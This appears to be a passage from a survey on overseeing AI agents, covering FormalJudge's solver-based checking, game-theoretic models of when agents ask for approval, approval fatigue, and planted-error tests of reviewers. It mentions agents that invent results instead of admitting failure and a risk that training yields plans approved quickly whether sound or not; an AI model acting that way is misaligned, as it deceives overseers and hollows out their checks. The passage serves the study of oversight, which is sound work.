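*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model and a logical solver together to judge what an agent has done. The model breaks the instruction into small facts, because a common method, asking another language model to judge the whole run at once, may overlook one requirement among many. Ordinary code reads facts such as prices from structured data, and the model extracts the rest. The software then writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and the solver, Z3, checks whether the facts satisfy them.

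In the paper's example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and adds that, if flying, the hotel must start on arrival day. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. FormalJudge checks two conditions:

- 750 ≤ 800, which is true.
- flight → (check-in ≥ arrival), which is false, because 15 March is before 16 March.

The solver therefore correctly rejects the booking, but the second condition doesn't match the instruction. "On arrival day" means the dates must be equal, whereas the condition accepts any later date. A hotel stay starting on 18 March would pass and leave the traveller without a room for two nights.

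Zhou and colleagues tested the method on runs by seven agents, using three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers harmful actions, VitaBench covers users' constraints, and Deceivers covers agents that invent results instead of admitting failure. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judging model, the average accuracy across the seven agents was:

| Benchmark | Model judges alone | Model writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
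|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge also made small models more useful as judges. With it, a 7-billion-parameter model detected deception by a 72-billion-parameter agent with over 90% accuracy.

The correct answers in these tests came from a majority vote of three language models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with language models, and a mistake counts as correct if at least two of them make it.

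Zhou and colleagues attribute FormalJudge's advantage over Python to formal proof, which can cover all possible inputs. This explanation is doubtful because FormalJudge, like the Python checks, examines one finished run with fixed values, and Python can evaluate 750 ≤ 800 as reliably as a solver. How FormalJudge divides up the requirements and extracts the facts probably matters more.

They trace most of the remaining errors to those same two steps. Even rare extraction errors add up. If a verdict depends on ten facts and the model gets each right 98% of the time, independently, all ten are right in only 0.98^10 ≈ 82% of runs. A wrong fact can make the solver reject a good run or accept a bad one, while a forgotten requirement can only make it accept a bad one. For example, if the model overlooks a customer's nut allergy, the solver can correctly prove that an order containing nuts meets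 every condition it was given.

### Games in which an agent may act or ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let the agent learn when to ask instead of following a fixed rule, and work out when its choice also serves the person. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and at the same time the person chooses to trust or to oversee. The action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the person oversees, in which case the person can correct or stop it. Unlike the driver in Li and colleagues' design, this person can't take control whenever they like.

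The main theorem says that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the person does not lose. It has two conditions:

- *The game has a shared potential.* Each side's value is a shared quantity Φ plus a separate term that its own choices can't change.
- *Being asked is a burden.* The person's separate term does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking.

When the agent switches from asking to acting, its value changes by the same amount as Φ. The person's value changes by that amount plus the change in their separate term. If the agent gains, Φ has risen and, under the second condition, the separate term hasn't fallen, so the person can't lose.

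Suppose Φ rises by 3 and the person saves effort worth 1, for a gain of 4. If the agent's questions had also kept the person informed and practiced, and this benefit was worth 6, losing it would leave the person 2 worse off overall. The second condition rules out such cases, although practice may be one of the main benefits of being asked.

Giving both sides the same reward satisfies both conditions and makes the theorem obvious. The hard part is then writing a reward that covers every unsafe action. If each side's reward can differ from a shared one by up to *κ* per step, the person's loss can be as large as 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99, this limit is 40, which is a weak guarantee when the penalty for an unsafe action is 50, as in one of the paper's tests.

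In that test, an agent had learned a route across a grid before lava appeared in three places along it. The simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know where the goal was, so each correction was a random safe step. After training, the agent reached the goal without entering the lava, and the two sides intervened at about 28% of steps. Overman and Bayati also tested the approach on office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The person in those tasks was also simulated, by a language model, so neither test shows how real people would respond.

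### Why too many requests lead to routine approval

Asking can fail even if both sides want the same outcome. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. The operator can't see this and estimates a 30% chance of a hazard. Fetching the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so the operator expects

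0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking costs 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

If the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a request raises the operator's estimate of the probability of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and the operator stops the robot. If the robot asked every time, a request would leave the estimate at 30%, and the operator would approve.

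With these values, stopping the robot is worthwhile only if the chance of a hazard is above 430/1,270, or about 34%. If 1 in 100 retrievals is hazardous and the robot asks about all of those, it can ask about at most about 2% of the safe ones before a request no longer justifies stopping it. Someone who approves every request may therefore be responding sensibly to an agent that asks too often, even though they will also approve the hazardous retrievals.

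### Whether people still check

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. Users who approve one request after another stop paying attention (approval fatigue). They also do less of the work themselves and so lose practice at judging it. If developers treat approvals as successes in training, later agents may get better at producing plans that people approve quickly, whether or not the plans are sound.

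The position paper's evidence for these steps varies in strength. It cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some of the other evidence comes from self-reports or from people writing essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a risk but don't show that it has happened.

Anthropic measured how people use its deployed agents and found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupt more often. The experienced users may have moved from checking every step to watching for problems, which could be a better use of their attention. Whether this is safer depends on how many harmful actions they notice in time to stop.

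Reviewing an AI's work can also be discouraging. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback made a difference. A filter for choosing conversations and a way to share them with colleagues helped, but the tutors still doubted their impact. The sample was small, and the tutors reviewed conversations afterwards instead of approving actions. Office workers who approve an AI's actions could have a similar problem, because they may never learn which approvals were mistakes.

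### What a verified approval step is worth

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 irreversible actions, 10 of which are harmful. The approval formula is true if a reviewer rejects 90% of the harmful actions and lets 1 through. It is also true if a tired reviewer rejects 10% of them and lets 9 through, or if someone approves everything and lets all 10 through.

The verified gate still ensures that nothing irreversible happens without a request, which the reviewer can refuse. But Faas and colleagues argue that routine approval provides no oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. A company's logs could all satisfy the formula while the company still falls short of the effective oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires.

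One response is graduated approval, in which fewer kinds of action need human approval as an agent proves reliable. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends keeping approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set. If requests become rarer and more selective, the reviewer learns more from each one, as in Tong's model.

Approvals are poor evidence of reliability if the reviewer didn't check the actions. Suppose a reviewer has approved 200 actions in a row. If they examined all 200 carefully and found no errors, an error rate of 1.5% or more is unlikely, because 0.985^200 ≈ 0.05. If they examined only 20, the same reasoning makes only error rates of about 14% or more unlikely (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The log is identical in both cases, so an agent could be given more freedom because a tired reviewer approved its actions without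 checking them.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to make approvals more meaningful. Software can check properties that need no human judgement, and the agent can present related changes together for review. Organisations can give reviewers breaks, make sure they don't benefit from approving, and look for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

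The most direct test is to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, engineers can estimate that about 3 of the 10 harmful actions would get through, provided that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work towards it. The harness also has to block planted errors even if the reviewer approves them:

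□(planted(*x*) → ¬execute(*x*)).
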